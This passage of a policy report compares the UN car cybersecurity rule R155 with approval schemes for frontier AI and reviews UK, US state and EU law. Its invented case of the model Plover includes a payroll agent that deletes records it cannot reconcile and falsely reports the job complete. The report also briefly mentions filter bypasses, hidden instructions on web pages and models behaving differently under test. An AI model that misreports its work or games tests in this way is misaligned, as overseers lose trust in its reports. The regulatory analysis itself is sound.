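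The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the problem in October. At its first session, it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind gave evidence next. Five weeks later, the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and makes recommendations for each.

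Four of these gaps concern powers that a vehicle approval authority already has. The government cannot compel access to a model, developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release, nobody independently verifies their claims, and no authority can restrict or halt deployment. The committee also wants mandatory incident reporting. The nearest equivalent in R155 is the carmaker's duty to report its monitoring results.

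In other respects the committee goes further than R155. It wants acceptable harm to be defined, and argues that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. Under R155, each carmaker states and defends its own limits. The committee also wants controls on training and on models that developers use internally before release, better protection for whistleblowers, and better redress for people who suffer harm.

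None of this is a call for type approval. The committee says no single approach is enough, and suggests combining targeted regulation with digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, an international convention and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It also wants regulation to become more flexible, which would be hard to reconcile with a scheme that fixed the approved version of a model too rigidly.

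Its economic argument is that Britain will benefit from AI only if people trust it. Using OECD estimates, it puts the possible gain from AI at up to £38 billion of additional output a year. That figure doesn't measure how much regulation would increase trust, so it can't show that approval would pay for itself.

Most advanced models come from American and Chinese firms, which the committee describes as beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Type approval offers a partial answer, because a Japanese carmaker has to meet British rules to sell cars in Britain even though Britain doesn't regulate factories in Japan. A government could set the same condition for AI models, at least hosted ones, although a foreign developer might decide that a small market isn't worth the trouble.

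On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced four principles for AI. According to the transcript published by Byrne, who chairs the business committee, people must be able to intervene when AI goes wrong, developers must report incidents rapidly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risk, and AI should serve the public good. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the companies. Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed his committee's report. They are still far from becoming law, and Burnham presented them as the start of a conversation ahead of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

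Any such regime depends on being able to check what developers do. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published on the legal website Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that it is possible to constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, an authority could tell whether a developer had complied with the terms of its approval, though compliance would not necessarily make the model safe.

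None of these proposals adapts R155 to AI. Salvador draws on aircraft and, to a lesser extent, on drugs. Smith builds on the stages of AI development, and the business committee's summary is based on recent AI incidents and AISI's work. Martin and Kelly's claim could support a scheme borrowed from any industry. Yet cars are in some ways a closer match for AI than aircraft or drugs, because R155 covers attackers who adapt and software that changes after sale, and it requires an assessment of the company as well as the product.

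### R155 applied to models: a construction

The scheme below was constructed for this report by matching each of the main duties in R155 to its nearest counterpart for a frontier model. The last column marks the counterparts that are unclear and lists the dispute that makes each one so.

| R155 duty | Counterpart for a frontier model | What the developer hands over | Is the counterpart clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
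| The carmaker holds a CSMS certificate for up to three years | Developer certificate, covering how the company manages risk across all its models | Process documents, a signed declaration, records of past risk decisions, access to staff | Clear |
| The authority approves each vehicle type | Model approval for one set of weights with its filters, standing instructions and tools | A digital fingerprint of the weights; a description of the training, safeguards, tools and forms of access | **Unclear:** updates |
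| The carmaker makes an exhaustive risk assessment | Safety case that covers theft, misuse and the model's own behaviour | The safety case, all test results and the assumptions behind each rating | **Unclear:** unpredicted behaviour |
| The carmaker considers every threat in Annex 5 | Threat list that the authority revises several times a year | An answer to every entry, giving the safeguard or the reason for having none | **Unclear:** unpredicted behaviour |
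| The carmaker manages risks from suppliers | Contractual duties for data vendors, cloud companies and downstream firms | Contracts, sources of training data, security audits of data centres, rules for downstream use | **Unclear:** repair after release |
| The authority tests a sample of the security measures | The authority repeats some of the developer's tests and adds its own | Access to the model with and without its filters, test code, full records of the results | **Unclear:** quality of outside assessors |
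| The carmaker monitors vehicles in use and responds to attacks | The developer monitors use of the model and repairs faults | A monitoring plan, deadlines for repairs, incident records | **Unclear:** repair after release |
| The carmaker reports at least once a year | Yearly report, with prompt notice of serious incidents | New attacks, incidents, evidence that the safeguards still work | Clear, apart from the interval |
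| The carmaker notifies the authority of relevant changes | Notice of changes to weights, filters, instructions or tools | A log of changes and the results of repeated tests | **Unclear:** updates |
| The authority can withdraw an approval or a certificate | Power to suspend one model, or to withdraw the developer certificate | A tested plan for cutting off access and moving customers to another model | **Unclear:** repair after release |
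| Duties last until no vehicle of the type is in operation | Duties last until nobody can run the model | A list of remaining users, a retirement date and a plan for the stored weights | **Unclear:** repair after release |

The developer certificate transfers most easily. Many of the grounds in Italy's checklist for failing a carmaker could apply to an AI company almost word for word. An auditor can spot such failings without understanding how a neural network works.

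The threat list needs more adaptation. Changing Annex 5 means amending a UN regulation, which would be far too slow for AI, so the authority would have to maintain the list itself. Early entries might include an employee copying the weights, a vendor supplying poisoned training data, a user disguising a forbidden request, and a web page with hidden instructions for any agent that reads it. The authority would use each developer's incident reports to extend the list, and every other developer would then have to respond to the new entries. Competitors rarely share such information voluntarily. The authority would probably keep some entries confidential, because a complete public list would also help attackers.

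Supplier duties are harder to carry over to AI because a model developer, unlike a carmaker, is often in the middle of its supply chain. The developer can set conditions in its contracts with data vendors and cloud companies, which are its suppliers. A downstream firm that builds its own product on the model is a customer, and it may connect the model to a payment system or patient database that the developer has never seen. The closest parallel in car regulation is a van that a second company converts into an ambulance. An AI scheme could likewise make the downstream firm responsible for what it adds, but the firm would still need information and fixes from the developer.

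For the sampled tests, the authority would need access to the model both with and without its filters. Testing the unfiltered version would show what a thief or a successful attacker could do with it, and testing the filtered version would show what ordinary customers can get. A statutory right of access would matter most here, because a developer that can refuse access can also choose which version to share.

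A yearly report is probably too infrequent because developers replace their models so quickly. ARI proposes that developers tell the US government every quarter how far they have automated AI research, and report any material change within four business days. An approval scheme could use similar intervals for other risks. Some American states and the EU already require developers to report, so the authority might be able to combine the reports.

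### An invented model, from training to retirement

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, plans to sell a hosted model called Plover. In January of year 1, Larkfield applies for a developer certificate. The authority sends in a commission, as Italy does when it audits carmakers.

The commission finds a warning on Larkfield's risk register that an engineer with ordinary access could copy the weights of any of the company's models. Larkfield had rated this risk with the points method from ISO/SAE 21434. The theft would take a week (1 point), a proficient person (3), confidential knowledge (7) and a standard computer (0), and the opportunity would be easy (1). The total is 12, which counts as highly feasible. Since Larkfield considers the impact severe, the risk value is 5, the highest possible. The warning has been pending a director's decision for seven months. The commission scores the relevant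 requirement 0, so Larkfield fails despite a good average.

The directors now require two people to approve any large transfer of data, and they limit how much can leave the servers in a day. Larkfield estimates that a thief would now need six months (17), expert skill (6), the same confidential knowledge (7) and a standard computer (0), and would have difficulty getting an opportunity (10). The new total is 40, which makes feasibility very low and reduces the risk value to 2. Larkfield passes a second audit in May and receives a certificate for three years.

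Training starts in June. Larkfield would first need an authorisation under Salvador's scheme, but not under a strict copy of R155. By September, its engineers are using an unfinished Plover to write the company's own software. The authority can check whether Larkfield follows the security processes described in its certificate application, but it has no model approval to refuse or suspend, because Larkfield is not yet selling anything. A government worried about internal use would have to add an approval step that R155 does not contain.

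In November, Larkfield applies for model approval. It submits the safety case, the fingerprint of the weights, the results of 400 tests and an answer to every entry on the threat list. It dismisses a few entries as irrelevant, including hidden instructions in images, because Plover processes only text. The authority repeats 20 of the tests, mainly on risks that Larkfield rated high, and adds ten of its own. In one of these, the filters miss requests for malicious code when the user writes in Finnish. The authority withholds approval until Larkfield repairs the filters, and grants it in February of year 2.

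That refusal supports the scheme, because the authority found a fault that the developer had missed. But the authority found it only because someone thought to test in Finnish. Neither Larkfield nor the authority can tell how many other faults another ten tests would have revealed, or whether Plover will do something that no test covered. That uncertainty gives rise to the dispute over unpredicted behaviour. The dispute over assessors arises because a less capable authority might only have repeated Larkfield's own tests.

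After Plover goes on sale, a payroll company builds an agent on it and gives the agent access to staff records and bank payments. The approved version could browse the web and run code but could not make payments. Larkfield's contract requires the payroll company to test what it adds and to report incidents. It is unclear whether the agent falls under Plover's approval or needs its own.

In May, Larkfield fine-tunes Plover to make it better with spreadsheets. It notifies the authority and repeats the safety tests, and three weeks later the authority extends the approval. Waiting three weeks for better spreadsheets does little harm. But Larkfield also adjusts its filters almost every day to block new attacks, and if each adjustment had to wait as long, the scheme would make Plover less safe. The dispute over updates is about which changes should have to wait for approval.

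In August, a user publishes a way to get past the filters. As with the remote-unlock service, the risk jumps even though the product has not changed. Larkfield identifies 300 accounts from its logs that have used the method, suspends them and strengthens the filters within two days. It reports the incident, and the authority adds the method to the threat list. Two other developers then find that the method works on their models too.

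October's incident is harder to deal with. The payroll agent is given the routine job of clearing a backlog, deletes the records it can't reconcile and reports that the work is complete. There is no attacker, and the requests in Larkfield's logs look ordinary. Larkfield learns of the deletion three weeks later, when the payroll company complains. That same day, Larkfield can stop the agent from deleting files. Changing Plover's tendency to finish a job by improper means would take further training, and Larkfield can't promise that it would work. This is the dispute over repair after release, which concerns detection as much as repair.

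Larkfield's first yearly report, in February of year 3, covers both incidents. By summer the company has a newer model and cuts the team that monitors Plover from 30 people to six. The authority discovers the cut at a surveillance audit and threatens to withdraw the developer certificate. Under the counterpart of paragraph 6.11, withdrawal would require the authority to reconsider the approvals of all Larkfield's models, including the new one. Larkfield restores the team. The threat works because the company has other models to sell, and it would have much less effect on a developer about to leave the market.

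Larkfield renews its certificate in year 4 and stops offering Plover to new customers. Two existing customers have contracts for another two years, so Larkfield must keep watching for attacks and maintaining the filters. The last of them leaves in year 6, and Larkfield shuts Plover down.

For a car, the duties would end there, but Plover's weights are still on a disk, and anyone who stole them could run the model again. To match the scrapping of a vehicle, a developer therefore has to delete every copy of the weights or protect them for as long as they exist. Larkfield could not do either if it had published the weights in year 2.

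## The case for overseeing the developer instead of the model

Most of the regulatory difficulty in Plover's history came from the model approval. The authority had to decide whether an improvement in spreadsheet work needed an extension, and it was unclear whether the approval covered the payroll agent. The developer certificate raised no such questions because it covered everything Larkfield did. Some people would therefore keep only the developer certificate from R155's two halves. An authority would oversee how a company builds, guards and sells its models, but would not approve individual models.

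*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, makes the fullest argument for overseeing the developer instead of the model. Entity-based regulation applies to a company because of some fact about it, such as its research spending, and imposes duties that concern the company's activities as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still allow some rules about models and their uses, but would give them less weight. They compare AI with banking and medicines, not cars, so the comparisons with R155 below are this report's own.

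### Why rules tied to a model age badly

A law on frontier models must define which models it covers, usually by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws need rough proxies, but they think training compute is becoming a worse indicator of how dangerous a model is.

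Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in the same month. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, and it did better on many tasks when given more computing time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Developers can also run dozens of small models in parallel on one task. In both cases, capability rises without any single model using more training compute.

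Counting the operations is also becoming harder. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, and it is unclear whether the computing used to generate that data counts toward the second model's total. Failed training runs raise a similar question. Legislators can settle these questions, but different states may do so differently, and companies can arrange their training to stay just below the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more models that are no longer at the frontier.

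A law could instead refer directly to dangerous abilities or tendencies. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about which ones matter and how to measure them. Such a law would also reward developers for not looking for dangers, since a developer that found none would escape regulation.

These are good reasons to distrust a threshold, but weaker reasons to reject model approval itself. R155 has a very crude trigger, the presence of at least one electronic control unit, and leaves the difficult judgements to the assessment. An AI law could likewise require approval for every general-purpose model from a large developer. A company that had avoided looking for dangers would then have no evidence to submit, and the authority could refuse approval.

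### Risks that belong to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue, without relying on thresholds, that some risks are not features of any single model. A spy might steal a new training method and use it to build a different model abroad. A developer might vet its staff badly and hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such things. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and the other is a weaker model with that knowledge. An authority that assessed each model separately could miss the danger.

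They explain the difference by comparing banks with drug companies. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because a hosted model depends every day on its developer's monitoring and security.

A connected car falls between the two. It is a manufactured object like a pill, but the remote-unlock service depended on a server the carmaker ran. R155 deals with this by adding a company certificate to type approval and keeping the product examination.

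*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also centres on oversight of company practices, but for a different reason. It recommends that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to develop frontier AI safely, and write more specific rules as knowledge improves. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers applied the principles. The recommendation assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for it. It also assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so close oversight is essential. Without it, each developer would decide what the law's principles meant.

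### What a large developer would have to do

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. A high threshold would spare start-ups and let a small regulator concentrate on a few companies. Legislators would also find it easier to track which companies are at the frontier than to follow changes in how those companies train models.

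They describe a range of possible duties without endorsing any particular set. The lightest is to disclose risky activities and any dangerous capabilities the company discovers. A stricter law could require written procedures for managing risk, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspection. A developer certificate modelled on R155 would be towards the strict end, because a company would need it before selling anything.

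Overseeing the developer avoids the need to define a "new model". A developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models it was training, storing or offering. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a substantial increase in capability or in the risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model or an update. Larkfield could have released its spreadsheet improvement without waiting three weeks. But someone would still have to decide what counts as "substantial", and the developer would usually make that decision first.

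A developer could split its spending among several companies to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. They admit that they have no very good solution if dangerous capabilities spread to smaller developers, and suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. R155 has less of this problem because it applies to carmakers whatever their revenue, although Britain exempts cars built in small series.

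### How far American law follows this pattern

Three American states have passed laws that mostly regulate the developer. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but some of its main duties begin a year later.

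All three combine a test for the model with a test for the company. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties apply to frontier developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested this kind of combination as a possible intermediate step. New York moved towards it while revising its law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the original bill covered models with training costs above $100 million and the final version follows California's definition.

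The model test still has some of the weaknesses that Ball and Ramakrishnan described. The laws count the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but do not mention computing used to generate training data. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a state department must review California's definitions every year to keep them current, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

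All three laws require a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages models it uses internally. The laws focus on catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of certain kinds, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or evading control. Fraud against thousands of individual customers would probably fall outside the definition, as would the payroll agent's deleted records.

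A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from that model. The report is the closest the state laws come to R155's examination of the vehicle type, but the developer may publish it on the day of release, and no official has to accept it first.

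The laws differ mainly in who checks the company. California requires no outside audit, though Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. A developer that follows a weak framework is therefore less exposed to penalties than one that sometimes breaks a demanding framework. Carmakers also set their own risk limits under R155, but the authority can reject their reasons.

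New York creates an office for AI within its Department of Financial Services, which fits the comparison with banks. The text from the New York State Senate (2026) allows the office to write rules and consider further reporting requirements. It does not require audits or make the office approve frameworks.

Illinois goes further with its General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which from 1 January 2028 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the framework and transparency duties. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. The auditor's report covers internal controls and any material failure to comply.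 Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

The Illinois audit resembles the Italian commission's visit to a carmaker, but the company chooses the auditor. The state receives a redacted report, whereas a vehicle approval authority can see trade secrets in confidence. An unfavourable audit in Illinois has no automatic consequence. The attorney general would have to sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold for large companies, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

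New York and Illinois require large developers of frontier models to register. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the administrative costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the state can ask for more information. This falls short of a licence because neither law requires an official to assess the company before it proceeds. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. California does not require registration.

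### How the EU differs

The EU's AI Act focuses more on individual models. Its strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against attackers and report serious incidents.

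A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter calls for a framework covering the developer's approach to risk, and a report on each model explaining why the developer considers the risks acceptable. The developer gives both to the Commission's AI Office but does not need its approval to release the model. A developer that does not sign the code has to show by other means that it complies with the act. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant developers have signed.

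Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, request access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

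The EU's AI Office has begun enforcing the AI Act by sending developers formal requests for information, the first of them on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October, it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had got into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents.

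The AI Office may also lack the staff for its task. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which considered the planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

| Rule | Who is covered | Main documents | Who checks | Main sanctions | Certificate needed before sale? |
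|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R155, company half | Makers of the vehicles it covers | Description of the CSMS, signed declaration | Approval authority or technical service | Withdrawal of the certificate | Yes |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of models with systemic risk | Framework; report on each model | AI Office | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; restriction, withdrawal or recall | No |
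| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework; transparency reports | No required audit; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | New state office; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No, but large developers must register |
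| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York | Independent auditor every year from 2028; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No, but large developers must register |

Current law therefore oversees developers without requiring them to obtain official approval before they sell a model. A carmaker without a CSMS certificate cannot obtain approval for a new vehicle type, but a developer in the three states can publish a framework that no official considers adequate and keep selling. The EU can remove a model from the market, but it does so after release, much as the American road-safety agency orders a recall.

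Developers have good reason to prefer oversight of the developer to oversight of the model. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the states' approach as the basis for a de facto national standard.

### Whether a sound company can still release an unsafe model

Suppose a government closed this gap by requiring a developer certificate but no model approval. Larkfield's processes had passed an audit, so it would have put Plover on sale with filters that missed requests for malicious code in Finnish. The authority found that fault only by testing the model.

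A carmaker with a sensible procedure for assessing risks can still misjudge one, so under R155 authorities also examine the vehicle type. Examining the product may be more important for AI, because a developer discovers much of what a model can do only after training it. An authority can therefore infer less about a model from its developer's good procedures than it could about a brake controller.

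Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se", because safety depends on the systems around a model and on continuous monitoring. This is persuasive for attacks that nobody has yet invented, but less so for the Finnish requests, where the fault was already in the product on the day of the test. The argument supports monitoring after release without showing that a check before release is useless.

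An audit of a developer can include checks on individual models. An auditor could select a recent release, follow it through the company's procedures, repeat some of the tests and ask why managers considered the results good enough. The Illinois law allows for this, since the auditor must judge whether the company followed its own framework. But it does not require the auditor to test a model, so an audit based on documents and interviews might be enough to comply. The EU's AI Office can already request a model and evaluate it.

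Sampling can miss faults when a developer sells many models. If a developer offers 12 models and one has a serious fault, an auditor who picks three at random has a one in four chance of choosing the faulty one, and may still miss the fault. The auditor can improve the odds by choosing the most capable models or those the developer released in a hurry. If a developer has only two or three main models, the auditor could examine all of them.

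Timing is a harder problem. A model that goes on sale the day after an annual audit might not be audited for a year, and Larkfield replaced Plover with a newer model within about 18 months, so an auditor would often be examining a product near the end of its commercial life. Sanctions are also awkward, because an authority that can act only against the company must choose between fining it and threatening its whole business. R155 lets the authority withdraw approval from one vehicle type and leave the rest on sale.

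A government could deal with both problems by giving the authority the power to call in models. Developers would notify the authority of major releases and changes. It could hold back any it wanted to test, and the rest would go ahead without approval. Larkfield's daily filter changes would never have to wait. But the authority would have to pick the right models to test from the developers' own descriptions, and a company that underestimated a model's abilities would probably describe it as routine.

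## The case against mandatory approval

An authority that can call in a model can also delay its release. Opponents of mandatory approval do not want governments to have that power over frontier models, at least for now. Some doubt that officials could use it well, and others expect it to raise costs or drive developers away.

### Whether approval suits the product

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the approval system for new medicines would work for frontier AI. It defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a company test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The tests and the veto reinforce each other. A company that needs approval runs more tests than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's methods more closely. It also has reason to behave well between applications, because it will soon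 seek approval for another drug. Larkfield restored its monitoring team for much the same reason.

Mandatory approval works for drugs because of conditions that took decades to develop. A drug is an identifiable molecule. Regulators know which companies are developing drugs and can observe their trials. They also know most of the harms a drug can cause, such as liver damage, and trials usually include enough patients to estimate how often these harms occur. After approval, doctors, insurers and courts help control how people use the drug.

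Frontier AI lacks many of these conditions. Fine-tuning a model or connecting it to new software can change its risks, so it is hard to define the product that needs approval. Evidence is also harder to combine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can learn from thousands of patients who took the same molecule, but two agents built on the same model may behave very differently.

The harms are deeply uncertain too. Regulators can list some possible harms but can't attach probabilities to them, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell point out that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, favours dangers that people have already thought of. Financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis had the same weakness and did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn in training to behave well during tests and differently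 in use.

Responsibility for a model is spread across many companies. A firm that deploys a model may make decisions that matter as much as the developer's, but it usually has less expertise, less money and less information about the model. If only the developer needs approval, the authority does not review those decisions, but if the deploying firm needs it too, a company like Plover's payroll customer has to produce evidence it may not be able to get.

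Enforcement is also difficult. Regulators could detect large training runs through the data centres that host them, but cheaper training methods might let smaller organisations build capable models without being detected, and laboratories could move abroad. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but no comparable workforce supervises AI developers.

Even the FDA struggles to enforce duties that continue after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite Moore and Furberg's research on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies, or 31%. Any scheme that relies on promises about what companies will do after approval could have the same problem. R155 gives authorities more regular leverage, through yearly reports and a company certificate that expires, but that doesn't prove that carmakers keep their promises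 better than drug companies do.

R155 answers part of the argument, because it is a working approval scheme that lacks some of the conditions found in medicine. It relies on the carmaker's reasoned judgement of the risks, not on probabilities from large samples. But approval then means less, showing only that a competent company has considered the known attacks and given acceptable reasons for its defences. That could be useful against theft and misuse of a model, where assessors can at least list the methods of attack, but it offers much less assurance about behaviour that nobody has foreseen.

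Carpenter and Ezell write that nothing in their analysis of approval for AI models should be read as an "impossibility result", and they expect regulators to learn from lighter rules. US drug regulation developed this way. Under a 1906 law, the federal government could inspect medicines and remove them from the market but could not veto them beforehand. It began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. These changes depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics as well as on public crises.

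Registration and incident reporting could play a similar role for AI by showing regulators which definitions work and which tests predict harm. The FDA, for example, learned to accept early signs such as tumour growth instead of waiting to see how long patients lived. Experimenting with different national rules does not always lower standards, either. Europe once had weaker drug approval than the United States and moved towards the American standard.

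Learning gradually is risky because, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, the worst harms may come first and be hard to recover from. Waiting for AI's equivalent of the sulfanilamide poisonings is reasonable only if that first disaster is likely to be small.

### What R155 cost carmakers

Mandatory approval can remove existing products from the market. From July 2024, every new mass-produced car in the EU had to comply with R155, and some carmakers withdrew old models instead of re-engineering them. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan and the 718 Boxster and Cayman in the EU but continued to sell them elsewhere. Volkswagen dropped the Up, a small city car, and the T6.1 van. Thomas Schäfer, who ran the Volkswagen brand, said the Up would have needed a completely new electronic architecture, which would have been too expensive.

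These were ageing designs. The Up went on sale in 2011 and the Macan in 2014, and Porsche already had an electric Macan to replace the petrol one. Other EU safety requirements also took effect in July 2024, so R155 cannot be blamed for every car that disappeared that summer. For Porsche and Volkswagen, the regulation probably hastened the end of models that had only a few years left.

The exemption for older types did not save them, because it covered only how the carmaker had developed the car. The carmaker still had to protect the car against the risks it identified, so the exemption was of little use if the car's electronics could not support the necessary protections.

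Reliable public figures for the cost of compliance are scarce. A hypothetical €60 million redesign would cost €100 per car if the maker expected to sell another 600,000 cars, but €3,000 per car if it expected to sell only 20,000. Such fixed costs are highest per car for old models and small producers, which is why British respondents supported an exemption for small series.

The official examination is a small part of the burden. Italy's audit of a company takes a three-person commission at most 48 person-days, far less work than redesigning a car's electronics. Carpenter and Ezell likewise find that the main cost of drug approval comes from the experiments before the decision. Hiring more officials would therefore shorten the queue but leave most of the expense.

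AI developers would have less trouble with old designs than carmakers, because they replace models quickly and can add filters without rebuilding the model, but delay would hurt them more. Larkfield waited three months for Plover's approval, about a sixth of the 18 months before a newer model replaced Plover. For a car that stays in production for seven years, three months is less than 4% of that time. An authority could reduce the delay by starting its tests while the developer was still fine-tuning the model, though it would have to repeat some of them on the finished version.

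Supporters of approval can also reply that a rule is sometimes meant to force withdrawals. If the Up's electronics could not support adequate defences, the EU was right to stop new sales. But nobody has shown how many attacks the withdrawals prevented, and prevented attacks are harder to observe than the models buyers lost.

### Whether a national law would cut off access

Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, fears that AI developers would withdraw their models as carmakers withdrew theirs. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that Reynolds told the BBC on 6 December that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law regulating frontier AI. He opposed legally requiring independent testing before release and said that no country could pass such a law on its own. According to Corbett (2026),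 in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear.

Reynolds was responding to growing pressure. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had just called for testing before release to become the norm. A week earlier, the prime minister had told MPs that AI had reached a tipping point. The business committee had already recommended that developers provide evidence of safety before release. The Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, who appeared on the same programme as Reynolds, went further and called for a pause in AI training.

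Officials worry more specifically that creating a new regulator could end the AI Security Institute's early access to American models, Constantin adds, citing the Guardian. The institute found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. Without early access, the government would learn of such capabilities only after release and have less time to prepare.

Mandatory approval could drive developers away, because Britain is a small market and most of the leading ones are based abroad. Porsche withdrew some models even from the EU, which is its home market and much larger than Britain, but it kept selling others there. An AI developer might similarly withhold one model from Britain, or release it there later, without leaving the country.

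Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. R155 works this way. American, Chinese and Korean companies have had to meet its requirements to sell new mass-produced cars in the EU, and China has based its own draft standard on it.

But one R155 approval could open many markets, which gave carmakers a stronger incentive than Britain could create alone. Byrne's reply is therefore more convincing for a group of countries than for Britain by itself. Reynolds's point that no country can do this alone supports acting jointly, but it does not settle whether approval would be a good idea if enough countries adopted it.

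Two examples suggest that AI developers will accept a good deal of regulation to keep a large market. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, made changes and restored the service about four weeks later. More recently, most of the relevant developers signed the EU's code of practice, despite the penalties behind the AI Act. However, neither Italy nor the EU required approval before release, so it is unclear whether developers would accept that too.

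Voluntary access is not secure either. A developer can end it for commercial reasons or because its own government objects, and Britain would have no legal remedy. The British government seems to recognise this. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This power is milder than requiring developers to pass tests before release, but if they are as sensitive to British law as Reynolds fears, they might object to it too.

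### Voluntary testing in the United States

The United States has more leverage than Britain over the leading developers, and its government has also chosen voluntary testing. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

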